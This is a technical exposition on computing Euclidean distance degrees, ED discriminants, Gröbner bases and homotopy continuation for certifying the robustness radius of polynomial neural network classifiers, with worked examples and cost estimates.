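$$\left(\frac{w_1x+b_1}{w_2x+b_2}\right)^{d}=-\frac{a_2}{a_1} .$$

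The fraction in brackets takes every real value except one exactly once. If $d$ is odd, there is one real zero. If $d$ is even, there are two when $a_1$ and $a_2$ have opposite signs and none otherwise, each with probability one half. The mean number of real zeros is therefore exactly 1 for every $d$, compared with 2.6 for a very wide network at $d=13$. The number of real zeros grows with the degree only if the network has enough hidden units.

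### Several inputs

For more than one input, Alexandr and colleagues prove an upper bound instead of an exact formula. By their Theorem 3.11, the expected number of real critical points in the infinite-width limit is at most

$$C_{n,\xi}\,d^{\,n/2} ,$$

where the constant $C_{n,\xi}$ depends on the number of inputs $n$ and on the input $\xi$, but not on $d$. The number of complex critical points for a network with at least $n$ hidden units grows like $d^n$ if $n$ stays fixed. With two inputs and $d=13$ there are 169 complex critical points, while $d^{\,n/2}$ is only 13.

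The exponent reflects how quickly the function varies. In the one-input calculation, the ratio of the slope's variance to the function's variance grows roughly as $d/2$, so the function changes substantially over distances of order $1/\sqrt d$. With $n$ inputs, a region of fixed size contains on the order of $d^{\,n/2}$ patches of that width, and each can contribute a few critical points.

Alexandr and colleagues go further and write that the real count grows like the square root of the complex one. For one input, this follows from their exact formula. For more inputs, an upper bound can't show that the count grows at all, but the argument about patches suggests that they are right.

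They compare the result with a classical one for random systems of $n$ homogeneous equations of degrees $d_1,\dots,d_n$. If the coefficients follow a particular normal distribution that is unchanged by rotations, the expected number of real solutions is $\sqrt{d_1\cdots d_n}$, the square root of the complex count. This number depends strongly on the distribution. For a polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable with independent standard normal coefficients, the expected number of real zeros grows only like $(2/\pi)\ln d$.

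This dependence limits what the theorem implies for a network in use, because training changes the distribution of the weights and neither the theorem nor the simulation covers trained weights. The bound also applies only to the average, so individual networks can exceed it.

No one can evaluate the bound for a given network, since the proof doesn't give a value for $C_{n,\xi}$. The bound describes large $d$ and fixed $n$, whereas practical polynomial networks tend to have small $d$ and large $n$. With $d=2$ and ten inputs, $d^{\,n/2}=32$ but there are only 20 complex critical points, so the bound is useful only if $C_{n,\xi}$ is below 0.625.

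When few critical points are real, a local search has fewer places to stop, but a solver that must find every complex critical point before it can identify the real ones does just as much work. For two inputs and $d=13$, such a solver computes all 169 critical points even if only a handful are real.

### Moving the input

As the input to a fixed network moves, the critical points move too. The equations have real coefficients, so non-real critical points come in complex conjugate pairs, and a non-real point can become real only by meeting its conjugate. The number of real critical points therefore usually changes when two real points meet and become a conjugate pair, or the reverse.

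The ED discriminant is the set of inputs for which two or more critical points coincide. Its classical name is the focal locus, or the evolute for plane curves (Rydell and Horobet, 2025, *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants*). Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) connect it with caustics in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, their study of how linear networks learn.

The parabola $x_2=x_1^2$ shows how the set arises. Its critical points for an input $(\xi_1,\xi_2)$ correspond to the roots of $2t^3+(1-2\xi_2)\,t-\xi_1$. This cubic has a repeated root exactly when

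$$2\,(2\xi_2-1)^3=27\,\xi_1^2 .$$

The equation describes a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at $(0,\tfrac12)$. Inputs above the curve have three real critical points, and inputs below it have one.

For any smooth plane curve, the evolute can also be described geometrically, as the set of the curve's centres of curvature. Suppose an input starts at a point $x$ of the curve and moves along the perpendicular, towards the inside of the bend. At first $x$ is the closest point of the curve in its own neighbourhood. This stops being true once the input is farther from $x$ than the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. When the distance equals that radius, the input is at the centre of the circle, and $x$ is a double critical point.

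A circle has only one centre of curvature, so its evolute is a single point. When the input is at that point, every point of the circle is critical. Rydell and Horobet prove that the circle is the only irreducible plane curve that has an input with infinitely many critical points. In $n$ dimensions such inputs form a set of dimension at most $n-2$, provided the ED degree isn't zero. An input that moves along a generic path will therefore miss them, but it will usually meet the rest of the ED discriminant, which typically has dimension $n-1$ and can separate one region from another.

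### The discriminant in the running example

Alexandr and colleagues use symbolic elimination to compute the ED discriminant for the two-input network whose boundary is a hyperbola. The discriminant is a curve of degree 6 with two separate pieces, one inside each branch of the hyperbola. Inputs between the pieces, such as the origin, have two real critical points, while inputs beyond either piece, such as $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$, have four.

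On the line $x_2=0$ the equation of the curve reduces to

$$(u+2)\,(27u^5-126u^3-82u^2+32u-76)=0$$

for the input $(u,0)$. It has two real solutions, $u=-2$ and $u\approx2.43$. The input $(-2,0)$ is therefore on the ED discriminant, which explains why it has the double critical point $(-0.8,\,0.4)$. The geometric description gives the same result. The best-fitting circle at $(-0.8,\,0.4)$ has radius $\sqrt{1.6}\approx1.265$, which is exactly the distance from $(-2,0)$.

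### Why the equations are ill-conditioned nearby

A problem is ill-conditioned if a small change in its data causes a much larger change in its solution. For a plane curve, let $r$ be the distance from the input to a critical point and $R$ the radius of the best-fitting circle there, with the input on the inside of the bend. If the input moves a small distance parallel to the curve, the critical point moves $1/(1-r/R)$ times as far. As the input approaches the ED discriminant, $r/R$ approaches 1 at the critical points that merge, so this factor grows without limit.

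The nearest point for $(-2,0)$ is about $(-0.832,\,-0.374)$, where the radius $R$ is 3.03, $r$ is 1.2265, and the factor is only 1.7. At the double point there is no finite factor, and the displacement grows as the square root of the input shift. Moving the input from $(-2,0)$ to $(-2-\delta,\,0)$ splits the double point into two real points, each about $0.52\sqrt\delta$ from the old position. Moving the input the other way produces two non-real points at similar distances. An input shift of 0.01 moves these points by about 0.05, and a shift of $10^{-6}$ moves them by about 0.0005, which is 500 times as far as the input moves.

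Standard computer arithmetic has relative rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$. At the double point, errors of that size change the computed solutions by around $10^{-8}$, which destroys half the correct digits. They can also give two equal real solutions small imaginary parts, so the program can't determine from the computed values whether the solutions are real.

Alexandr and colleagues describe the same effect through the matrix of partial derivatives of the Lagrange equations. Where this matrix is invertible, each critical point moves smoothly with the input. Where its determinant is zero, critical points collide or stop being isolated. Up to sign, the determinant is $\nabla B^{\top}\operatorname{adj}(I-\lambda H)\nabla B$ from the Kac–Rice integral. For the input $(-2,0)$, it is about 42.6 at the nearest point and 0 at the double point. Newton's method, which numerical solvers use to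 refine a solution, solves a linear system with this matrix at every step, so it becomes unreliable when the determinant is close to zero.

The distances are much less sensitive. For the input $(-2.01,0)$, the two critical points near $(-0.8,\,0.4)$ are about 0.1 apart, but their distances from the input differ by only about 0.0002. The robustness radius is never ill-conditioned as a function of the input because, by the triangle inequality, moving the input by $\delta$ changes its distance to the boundary by at most $\delta$.

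An incomplete list of critical points is the greater risk for a certificate. At $(-2,0)$ critical points collide, so a solver can find at most three distinct ones, although the ED degree is 4. Unless the solver also determines multiplicities, this shortfall looks the same as a lost solution. Rydell and Horobet note that a critical point can also move into a singular point of the hypersurface or off to infinity, and in both cases the count falls below the ED degree even if the solver has lost no solution.

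### Crossing the discriminant and changing the nearest point

Suppose the input moves from $(-2.01,0)$ to $(-1.99,0)$. The number of real critical points falls from four to two, but the nearest point moves by only about 0.01. The two that disappear are near $(-0.8,\,0.4)$, farther from the input than the nearest point.

When real critical points merge, usually exactly two of them do. The resulting double point isn't a local minimum of the distance, so the nearest point on the decision boundary must be somewhere else.

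The exceptions occur when at least three critical points merge. For a curve, this happens at the cusps of the evolute. In the running example, the left piece of the ED discriminant has its cusp at about $(-1.67,\,0.09)$. For this input, three critical points merge at $(-0.75,\,0.17)$, which is also the nearest point, at a distance of 0.92. If the input moves farther left along the hyperbola's axis of symmetry, the nearest point splits into two equally near points. Near the cusp, the location of the nearest point is ill-conditioned.

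The nearest point can also jump when the number of real critical points doesn't change. As the input $(u,0)$ moves left from $u=0$, a new pair of real critical points appears at $u=-2$ on the upper part of the left branch. One of them is a local minimum of the distance, but the nearest point stays on the lower part until $u\approx-2.618$, where both local minima are at a distance of 1.807. After that the upper one is nearer, so the nearest point jumps by about 1.6 while the number of real critical points remains four.

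Rydell and Horobet define the bisector locus as the set of inputs with two different critical points at the same distance, together with the limits of such inputs. The nearest point jumps only at inputs in this set, but not at every one, because a third critical point may be closer than the two tied ones.

The number of real critical points is constant within any region that the ED discriminant doesn't cross. Rydell and Horobet point out that a solver can therefore follow only the real critical points from one input to another, which reduces its work. This is safe only if the path between the inputs stays within one region. On the same path as before, a solver that started at the origin with both real critical points and followed them to $(-3,0)$ would miss the pair that appears at $u=-2$. It would return 2.160 instead of 2.128, the same error as a downhill search that starts on the wrong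 side. Following all four complex solutions avoids this error, provided that the path goes around the discriminant through complex inputs.

### Real critical points of an attention module

Alexandr and colleagues consider symbolic elimination infeasible for lightning self-attention, so they map the regions by sampling. They use a module with two tokens, embedding dimension 2, one output dimension and an attention matrix of rank 1. Its input has four entries and the ED degree is 17. They draw the weights once from a standard normal distribution and keep them fixed.

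Non-real critical points come in pairs and the total, 17, is odd, so every generic input has an odd number of real critical points, and therefore at least one. This agrees with the form of the boundary polynomial, which is a cubic form plus a constant. For generic weights, this polynomial takes both signs, so the two classes tie somewhere.

To visualize the four-dimensional input space, they cut it with two-dimensional planes in random directions. In each plane they sample 15,000 inputs from a 6 by 6 window. For each sample they use homotopy continuation to follow all 17 complex critical points from a starting input, and count how many end at real points. This takes 255,000 paths per plane. Colouring the samples by this count shows the regions where the count is constant, and the borders between colours approximate the ED discriminant.

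Two of the three published windows are centred on the starting input. The third is centred at $(-7,4)$ in the coordinates of its plane, where Alexandr and colleagues found a region in which nine of the 17 critical points are real.

The samples are on average about 0.05 units apart, so they can miss narrow regions. The three windows also cover only a small part of the input space of one random module. The results show that the real count varies with the input, but they don't establish that nine is the maximum for this module or what counts are typical after training.

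## What can symbolic elimination compute?

Symbolic elimination solves polynomial equations exactly, without rounding, by replacing them with simpler ones, for example ones with fewer unknowns. For a small network, it can find the ED degree, all the critical points and the equation of the ED discriminant, which is the set of inputs where critical points coincide. These computations use ideals and Gröbner bases, and the parabola is simple enough to show both in full.

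### Ideals and Gröbner bases

Suppose the boundary is the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$ and the input is $(12,\,\tfrac{15}{2})$. The equation of the parabola and the condition that $x-\xi$ is parallel to the gradient are

$$f=x_1^2-x_2=0,\qquad g=x_1x_2-7x_1-6=0 .$$

The ideal generated by $f$ and $g$ is the set of all polynomials $af+bg$, where $a$ and $b$ can be any polynomials. Every member of the ideal is zero wherever $f$ and $g$ are both zero, so adding members to the list of equations loses no solutions. One useful member is

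$$h=(7-x_2)f+x_1g=x_2^2-7x_2-6x_1 .$$

To find useful members of the ideal systematically, a program first ranks the terms, for example by total degree, breaking ties in favour of $x_1$. The highest-ranked term of a polynomial is its leading term. A Gröbner basis is a finite list of polynomials in the ideal such that the leading term of every nonzero polynomial in the ideal is divisible by a leading term from the list. The polynomials $f$ and $g$ are not a Gröbner basis, because neither $x_1^2$ nor $x_1x_2$ divides $x_2^2$, the leading term of $h$. Adding $h$ completes the basis. Buchberger's algorithm, the standard method, combines pairs of polynomials so that their leading terms cancel, as happened here, and stops when this produces nothing new.

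Only three terms, $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are not divisible by any of the leading terms $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. Their number is the degree of the ideal, which equals the number of solutions counted with multiplicity. The parabola's ED degree is therefore 3, which we found without solving any equations.

The basis also leads to the solutions. Multiplying $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $x_1$, and simplifying with $f$ and $g$, gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $7x_1+6$. The coefficients of these products form a 3-by-3 matrix whose eigenvalues, $3$, $-1$ and $-2$, are the first coordinates of the critical points. The points are $(3,9)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-2,4)$, and the nearest to the input is $(3,9)$, about 9.12 away. Finkel and Rodriguez (2025), in *The Euclidean distance degree of one-parameter anchored multiview varieties*, mention a larger problem from computer vision, locating a point from three photographs.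 It has 47 critical points, and earlier researchers solved it as an eigenvalue problem for a 47-by-47 matrix.

### Elimination

Now rank every term that contains $x_2$ above every term that doesn't. With this ranking, the Gröbner basis of the same ideal is

$$x_2-x_1^2,\qquad x_1^3-7x_1-6 .$$

The second polynomial no longer contains $x_2$. For a general input $(\xi_1,\xi_2)$ it becomes, up to a constant factor, the familiar cubic $2x_1^3+(1-2\xi_2)x_1-\xi_1$. Eliminating a variable means keeping only the members of the ideal that don't contain it. Geometrically, this projects the solutions onto the remaining coordinates and may add limit points.

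Projection can discard information that a verifier needs, such as whether a critical point is real. If we add the equation $s=\|x-\xi\|^2$ and eliminate $x_1$ and $x_2$, we get the ED polynomial, whose roots are the squared distances to the critical points. For the parabola and the input $(0,\,0.4)$, it has a root at 0.16 and a double root at 0.15. The root 0.16 belongs to the real point $(0,0)$, so the true distance is 0.4. The root 0.15 comes from two non-real critical points with $x_1^2=-0.1$. Taking the smallest root would give a radius of 0.387, which is safe but smaller than the true distance.

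A non-real critical point can have a real squared distance only at exceptional inputs. Its conjugate is also a critical point, and their squared distances are conjugate, so if one is real, the two are equal. Rydell and Horobet prove that for a generic input no two critical points have the same squared distance.

### Saturation

Saturation removes unwanted solutions. Saturating an ideal by a polynomial $p$ adds every polynomial $q$ for which $p^m q$ is in the ideal for some $m$. For example, the equation $x_1x_2=0$ describes two lines, and saturating by $x_1$ leaves only the line $x_2=0$. Saturating by several polynomials at once removes the solutions where they are all zero, except those that are limits of solutions it keeps.

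Singular points make this step necessary. On the curve $x_2^2=x_1^3$, the condition that $x-\xi$ is parallel to the gradient holds at the cusp for every input, because the gradient is zero there. Substituting the curve's points $(t^2,t^3)$ into that condition gives

$$t^3\,(3t^4+2t^2-3\xi_2t-2\xi_1)=0 .$$

The quartic factor gives the four critical points, and the factor $t^3$ gives the cusp with multiplicity 3. Saturating by the partial derivatives lowers the degree of the ideal from 7 to 4, the correct ED degree. The saturation removes the cusp even when the cusp is the nearest point.

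### Computing the ED degree

Algorithm 2 of Alexandr and colleagues combines these steps for a network with fixed parameters:

1. Choose a random input $\xi$.
2. Form a matrix with two rows, $\xi-x$ and $\nabla B(x)$.
3. To the equation $B=0$, add the equations that set every 2-by-2 minor of this matrix to zero. A minor is the determinant of a square block, and all of them are zero exactly when the rows are parallel.
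4. Saturate by the partial derivatives of $B$.
5. Return the degree of the resulting ideal.

The method comes from Draisma and colleagues, who implement it in five lines of code for Macaulay2, a computer algebra system. With $n$ inputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ minors. For $n=2$ there is one, which is the quadratic $C$ in the running example, and for a 784-pixel image there are 306,936. The saturation step is unnecessary if the boundary has no singular points.

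Exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the random input is generic. Rydell and Horobet therefore treat ED degrees found from a single input as conjectures. If the solution set is finite, the returned degree can be too low but not too high, so rerunning the algorithm with other inputs is a useful check. For a certified answer, they keep the input's coordinates as unknowns and compute the whole ED polynomial. Its degree in $s$ is the ED degree, but the computation is much larger.

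Exact arithmetic settles the question of multiplicity. For the running example and the input $(-2,0)$, the ideal that Alexandr and colleagues compute contains the double point as an exact square, which shows that the fourth solution coincides with another rather than having been lost.

*Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (Huang and Rodriguez, 2026) presents a package that automates the calculation. The package also handles weighted distances, in which each squared coordinate difference has its own positive factor. For the surface $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^3-x_3^2=0$, it returns 5 for ordinary distance and 9 for random weights. Huang and Rodriguez call 9 the generic ED degree, where "generic" refers to the weights. For a robustness radius in ordinary Euclidean distance, the relevant number is 5.

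The package can also print the equations of the critical points. For the same surface, with input $(1,12,2)$ and weights $(1,1,2)$, one of these equations is $12x_1-x_2=0$, so all the critical points are in the plane that contains the input and the surface's axis of symmetry.

Huang and Rodriguez include polynomial neural networks among their examples, but they measure distances between functions. For each of the architectures $(3,1,1)$ and $(3,2,1)$, with squaring activations and no biases, they compute a generic ED degree of 13 for the set of functions the network can represent. These degrees concern the representable function nearest to a given polynomial, so they don't bound the number of critical points on a decision boundary.

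### Computing the ED discriminant

Algorithm 3 of Alexandr and colleagues treats the input as unknown. It starts from the Lagrange equations

$$B(x)=0,\qquad x-\xi-\lambda\nabla B(x)=0 ,$$

and forms the matrix of their partial derivatives with respect to $x$ and $\lambda$:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla B^{\top}&0\\ I-\lambda H&-\nabla B\end{pmatrix},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $B$. If $J$ is invertible at a critical point, that point is isolated and simple. The algorithm therefore adds the equation $\det J=0$, saturates by the $n$-by-$n$ minors of $J$ and eliminates $x$ and $\lambda$. The remaining equations contain only the input's coordinates. Finally, it removes repeated factors.

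For the parabola, with $B=x_2-x_1^2$, the Lagrange equations are

$$x_2=x_1^2,\qquad x_1-\xi_1+2\lambda x_1=0,\qquad x_2-\xi_2-\lambda=0,$$

and the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}-2x_1&1&0\\1+2\lambda&0&2x_1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=4x_1^2+1+2\lambda .$$

Setting it to zero gives $\lambda=-\tfrac12-2x_1^2$. The saturation changes nothing here, because one of the 2-by-2 minors is $-1$ everywhere. Substituting $\lambda$ into the Lagrange equations gives

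$$\xi_1=-4x_1^3,\qquad \xi_2=3x_1^2+\tfrac12 .$$

Hence $x_1^2=(2\xi_2-1)/6$ and $\xi_1^2=16x_1^6$, and eliminating $x_1$ leaves the curve already found from the cubic's repeated roots:

$$27\,\xi_1^2=2\,(2\xi_2-1)^3 .$$

The input $(4,\,\tfrac72)$, for example, satisfies this equation. Its critical cubic is $2(x_1+1)^2(x_1-2)$, so $(-1,1)$ is a double critical point.

The published algorithm has three misprints:

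- It describes $J$ as an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, although a proof later in the same paper uses the correct size, $n+1$ by $n+1$. An $n$-by-$n$ matrix has only one $n$-by-$n$ minor, its determinant, so the saturation would remove every solution.
- It adds $\det J=0$ to the equation $B=0$ alone. Without the other Lagrange equations nothing connects $x$ to the input, and the elimination would return no condition on $\xi$.
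- It keeps only two input coordinates at the end. With three inputs the discriminant is usually a surface, and its projection onto two coordinates usually fills the plane, so again no condition would remain.

Even with these corrections, the saturation can remove too much. For a sphere in three dimensions, the determinant is zero only when the input is the centre. There $J$ has rank 2, so all its 3-by-3 minors are also zero and the algorithm returns an empty discriminant, even though every point of the sphere is critical for the centre. Saturating by the partial derivatives of $B$, as in the ED degree calculation, would keep the centre. But for a pair of crossing lines, it would remove the crossing point $(-\tfrac35,-\tfrac15)$, where the boundary is singular. Alexandr and colleagues report this point as the discriminant.

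### Inputs with infinitely many critical points

Rydell and Horobet give an algorithm for finding inputs like the centre of the sphere, and they call the set of these inputs the infinite ED discriminant. The algorithm uses the fact that a system has finitely many complex solutions exactly when, for each variable, its Gröbner basis has a leading term that is a power of that variable alone. The basis for the parabola meets this condition because its leading terms include $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. For the unit circle, the equations are $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ and $\xi_2x_1-\xi_1x_2=0$. At the centre, the second equation becomes $0=0$. The only leading term left is $x_1^2$, which is not a power of $x_2$, so there are infinitely many solutions.

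To apply the test to all inputs at once, the algorithm computes a Gröbner basis in which the coefficients of the leading terms are polynomials in $\xi$. It then distinguishes three cases:

- If every variable has a power of its own with a constant coefficient, no input has infinitely many critical points.
- If some variable has no such power, a generic input in the current set has infinitely many critical points, and the algorithm records the set.
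- Otherwise, the test can change its result only where one of the coefficients is zero. The algorithm restricts the inputs to each such set and repeats the calculation there.

Each repetition lowers the dimension of the set of inputs, so the algorithm eventually stops.

For the ellipsoid $x_1^2+4x_2^2+4x_3^2=4$, the result is the axis of rotation. For a torus, it contains the axis, the circle at the centre of the tube, and some non-real lines. For the curve where the unit sphere meets the surface $x_3=x_1x_2$, it is only the sphere's centre. Symmetric network boundaries behave the same way. For a lightning self-attention module with embedding dimension 1 and at least three tokens, a generic input on the boundary's axis of symmetry has infinitely many complex critical points.

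Such inputs still have a well-defined robustness radius. Rydell and Horobet prove that the critical points for any input lie on finitely many spheres centred at that input, so there are only finitely many squared distances to compare. At the centre of the unit circle, for example, the ED polynomial is $(s-1)^2$ and gives the correct radius, 1.

### Rational coefficients

A Gröbner basis program must check after each cancellation whether a coefficient is exactly zero, because that determines the next leading term. A rounding error of $10^{-16}$ in place of a zero would change the steps that follow. Programs therefore usually work with rational numbers.

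Trained weights are floating-point numbers, which are integers multiplied by powers of two, so they can be written as fractions without error. In the common 32-bit format, the integers have up to 24 binary digits. In a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, a coefficient of a logit contains products of three weights, which need up to 72 binary digits before the elimination starts.

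Rounding the weights to short fractions keeps the numbers small but changes the network. To apply the rounded network's exact radius to the original network, we need a bound on the difference between their logits, just as we do when we replace an activation function with a polynomial approximation.

A change of axes reduces a network with few hidden units to a smaller problem, but making the new axes perpendicular and of unit length usually introduces square roots. One can keep the coefficients rational by leaving the perpendicular axes at different lengths and using a weighted distance to compensate for the difference.

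### Why the cost rises steeply

Elimination produces polynomials much larger than the ones it starts from. In the running example, $B$ has five terms and no coefficient larger than 8 in absolute value. Its ED discriminant has 27 terms, with coefficients up to 2,409.

Rydell and Horobet's timings show how quickly this gets out of hand. One of their surfaces, which they call a volcano, has a polynomial of degree 6 in three variables and an ED degree of only 10. They report these times on a 2.6 GHz processor:

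| Computation | Time |
|---|---:|
| Infinite ED discriminant | 6 seconds |
| ED degree | 3 minutes |
| ED discriminant | 4 minutes |
| Discriminant of the ED polynomial | 15 hours |
| Bisector locus | did not finish |

The discriminant of the ED polynomial vanishes at the inputs where two of the polynomial's roots coincide. One component of this set is a surface of degree 38 whose equation has 1,166 terms.

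The ED degree predicts these times poorly. Rydell and Horobet construct another surface, of degree 10, around a space curve, so that each generic point of the curve has infinitely many critical points on the surface. The input $(5,7,11)$ has only 12 critical points, but solving the standard equations takes 45 minutes. Each critical point lies on a line through the input and a point of the curve. Solving for the point of the curve instead takes 0.007 seconds and finds the same number of critical points.

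Without such a shortcut, the computation becomes harder as the number of solutions and the number of variables grow. The matrix that gives the critical points has one row per solution, which means 118,096 rows for a squaring network with ten inputs and two wide hidden layers. Computing the ED discriminant involves $2n+1$ variables, since the input's coordinates are unknown too, and in the worst case the degrees in a Gröbner basis grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The attention module for which Alexandr and colleagues resorted to sampling has only four input coordinates, but its ED discriminant already requires nine variables.

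## How does homotopy continuation find the nearest boundary point?

Homotopy continuation starts from a polynomial system whose solutions are known, gradually deforms it into the system to be solved, and follows the solutions as they move. It works with rounded numbers, so it avoids the huge exact polynomials that elimination produces. The boundary's critical points solve a system in several unknowns, but an equation in one unknown is enough to illustrate every step.

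### Following the roots of a cubic

Alexandr and colleagues illustrate the method with the cubic

$$F(z)=z^3-4z^2+8z-8=(z-2)(z^2-2z+4),$$

whose roots are $2$ and $1\pm i\sqrt3$. The start is $G(z)=z^3-1$, with roots $1$ and $-\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$. *Exact Bivariate Polynomial Factorization in Q by Approximation of Roots* (2010) uses the same kind of start, $z^d-1$, for any polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable. Its $d$ roots are evenly spaced on the unit circle. The homotopy is

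$$H(z,t)=\zeta\,(1-t)\,G(z)+t\,F(z),\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where $\zeta$ is a nonzero complex number. At $t=0$ its roots are those of $G$, and at $t=1$ they are those of $F$.

Mathematicians usually choose $\zeta$ at random, but $\zeta=1$ happens to work for this cubic. The homotopy is then

$$H(z,t)=z^3-4t\,z^2+8t\,z-1-7t ,$$

which has exactly one real root for every $t$ between 0 and 1. That root moves along the real line from 1 to 2. The other two move from $-\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$ to $1\pm i\sqrt3$, one above the real line and one below it.

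To follow a root, differentiate $H(z(t),t)=0$ with respect to $t$. This gives the Davidenko equation,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial H}{\partial t}.$$

For a system in several unknowns, $\partial H/\partial z$ is the matrix of partial derivatives, and the equation is well defined as long as that matrix is invertible.

At $t=0$ and $z=1$ the derivatives are $\partial H/\partial z=3$ and $\partial H/\partial t=-3$, so $z$ initially increases at rate 1. The predictor step moves along this tangent. With a step of 0.1 in $t$, it predicts $z=1.1$. The corrector step then fixes $t=0.1$ and applies Newton's method, which subtracts $H/(\partial H/\partial z)$:

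$$1.1-\frac{0.027}{3.55}\approx1.09239 .$$

A second correction gives 1.09235, accurate to all five decimals. The first correction cut the error from 0.0077 to 0.00005, and the second cut it to about a billionth. Bates, Breiding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* that Newton's method doubles the number of correct digits at each step once it is close enough to a regular solution, meaning one where the matrix of partial derivatives is invertible.

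The predictor alone isn't accurate enough. Ten tangent steps of 0.1 without corrections end at 1.964 instead of 2, because each step starts from the inaccurate point where the last one ended. The corrector removes that error by solving $H=0$ near the predicted point. If the corrector doesn't converge, the software Alexandr and colleagues use shortens the step and tries again.

### Why the factor is complex and random

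If two solutions collide along the way, the matrix becomes singular and the tracker can no longer distinguish their paths. A collision is unavoidable if the homotopy has only real coefficients and the start has a different number of real roots from the target. For example, deforming $z^2-1$ into $z^2+1$ with $\zeta=1$ gives $z^2=1-2t$, and both roots reach 0 at $t=\tfrac12$.

With $\zeta=i$ the same deformation gives

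$$z^2=\frac{i(1-t)-t}{i(1-t)+t}.$$

The right-hand side keeps absolute value 1 as it moves from $1$ through $i$ to $-1$, so each root moves a quarter of the way around the unit circle and the roots never meet. In this example, any $\zeta$ that isn't real keeps the roots finite and separate. Partway along the path, the roots collide if $\zeta$ is positive and go to infinity if it is negative.

The general argument is similar. Dividing $H$ by $\zeta(1-t)+t$ doesn't change its solutions, and turns it into

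$$(1-s)\,G+s\,F,\qquad s=\frac{t}{t+\zeta(1-t)} .$$

The factor $\zeta$ therefore only changes the route that $s$ takes through the complex plane from 0 to 1. Solutions collide or escape to infinity at finitely many values of $s$. If $d$ is one of them, the route passes through $d$ only if

$$\zeta=\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-d}{d}$$

for some $t$ between 0 and 1. As $t$ varies, these values of $\zeta$ form a single ray from the origin. Finitely many rays have no area, so a random complex $\zeta$ avoids them all with probability one. *Newton polytopes and numerical algebraic geometry* (2020) proves this for general systems. The method is known as the gamma trick, since most texts write the factor as $\gamma$.

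For the cubic, roots collide at $s\approx-0.219$, $s\approx-0.092$ and $s\approx1.280\pm0.330i$. The unsafe values of $\zeta$ lie on the negative real axis and on two rays at about $\pm145°$ from the positive real axis, so $\zeta=1$ was safe.

The Parameter Continuation Theorem, which Bates and colleagues attribute to Morgan and Sommese, covers any family of polynomial systems with complex parameters. Suppose the system has $N$ regular solutions for generic parameters. If a path in parameter space avoids the exceptional parameters, except perhaps at its end, the $N$ solution paths lead to every isolated solution of the target system. Exceptional parameters satisfy a complex equation, which is equivalent to two real equations, so a typical path misses them just as a typical line in space misses a given curve. When the parameters are real, there may be only one real equation, and the exceptional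 set can separate two points so that every real path between them crosses it.

### The certification algorithm

Algorithm 1 of Alexandr and colleagues applies this to a network, an input $\xi$ and a requested radius $\epsilon$:

1. Find the predicted class $c$ and set the robustness radius to infinity.
2. For each rival class $c'$, form the $n+1$ Lagrange equations in the coordinates of $x$ and $\lambda$.
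3. Choose a start system and a random complex factor, and follow every path from $t=0$ to $t=1$.
4. Keep the real endpoints and compute their distances from $\xi$. If the smallest is below the current radius, it becomes the new radius.
5. After the last rival, return "certified" if the radius is greater than $\epsilon$, and "not certified" otherwise.

In floating-point arithmetic, a solution counts as real if its imaginary parts are smaller than a chosen tolerance. The algorithm doesn't check singular points of the boundary. For generic output biases the boundary has none, but otherwise a program has to find them separately.

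The two-input network with boundary polynomial $B=-8x_1^2-2x_1x_2+3x_2^2-6x_1-2x_2$ predicts the first class at $(0,1)$. Varying one coordinate at a time showed that the robustness radius there is at most 0.112. Algorithm 1 gives the exact value. There is one rival, and its three Lagrange equations have degree 2. A start system with $2^3=8$ solutions leads to the four critical points, and the other four paths diverge. Two of the critical points are real:

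| Critical point | Distance from $(0,1)$ |
|---|---:|
| $(0.098,\;0.963)$ | 0.105 |
| $(-0.875,\;0.584)$ | 0.969 |

The robustness radius is therefore about 0.105. The algorithm certifies a radius of 0.10 and rejects 0.11, even though changing a single coordinate by up to 0.11 never produces a tie.

A classifier with ten classes needs nine such computations. The paths in each computation are independent, so a program can follow them in parallel.

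### Choosing the start system

*Homotopy techniques for analytic combinatorics in several variables* (2022) treats the number of paths as determining how much computation the method requires. The start system needs at least as many solutions as the target system, but each extra solution adds a path that does not lead to a useful result.

The simplest choice is a total-degree start. It replaces each equation of degree $D$ with one like $z^D=1$ in a single unknown, so its solutions are all the combinations of roots of 1. With 8 inputs and a cubic activation in one hidden layer, the nine Lagrange equations have degree 3, which gives $3^9=19{,}683$ paths. There are at most 765 critical points, so at least 96% of the paths are wasted.

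A multihomogeneous start reduces the waste by separating $\lambda$ from the coordinates of $x$. The boundary equation doesn't contain $\lambda$, and each of the other eight equations has degree 2 in $x$ and degree 1 in $\lambda$. The start system can therefore replace the boundary equation with a product of three linear expressions in $x$, and each of the others with a product of two linear expressions in $x$ and one in $\lambda$. A solution makes one factor of each equation zero. Exactly one of the eight equations must determine $\lambda$, which leaves two choices of factor in each of the other seven and three in the boundary equation, for a total of $8\cdot2^7\cdot3=3{,}072$ solutions.

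A polyhedral start, due to Huber and Sturmfels, uses a system whose equations have the same terms as the target's but random coefficients. To solve that system, the program first multiplies each term by a suitable power of a new parameter. When the parameter is near zero, only two terms in each equation matter for any given group of solutions, and two-term equations can be solved by taking roots. The number of paths equals the mixed volume, the bound on the ED degree that depends only on which terms are present.

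Breiding and colleagues give a small example, the curve

$$x_1^2x_2^2-3x_1^2-3x_2^2+5=0$$

with the input $(0.025,\,0.2)$. A total-degree start has $4^3=64$ paths, while a polyhedral one has 12. All 12 lead to critical points, and in this unusual case all the critical points are real.

For the network with eight inputs and cubic activation, the polyhedral start has 765 paths. With at least eight hidden units, every path leads to a solution. With six hidden units, the boundary is a cylinder and the ED degree is only 189, but the polyhedral start still has 765 paths because generic weights produce every possible term. Changing the axes so that only six coordinates matter reduces the count to 189.

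| Start system for 8 inputs and cubes | Paths |
|---|---:|
| Total degree | 19,683 |
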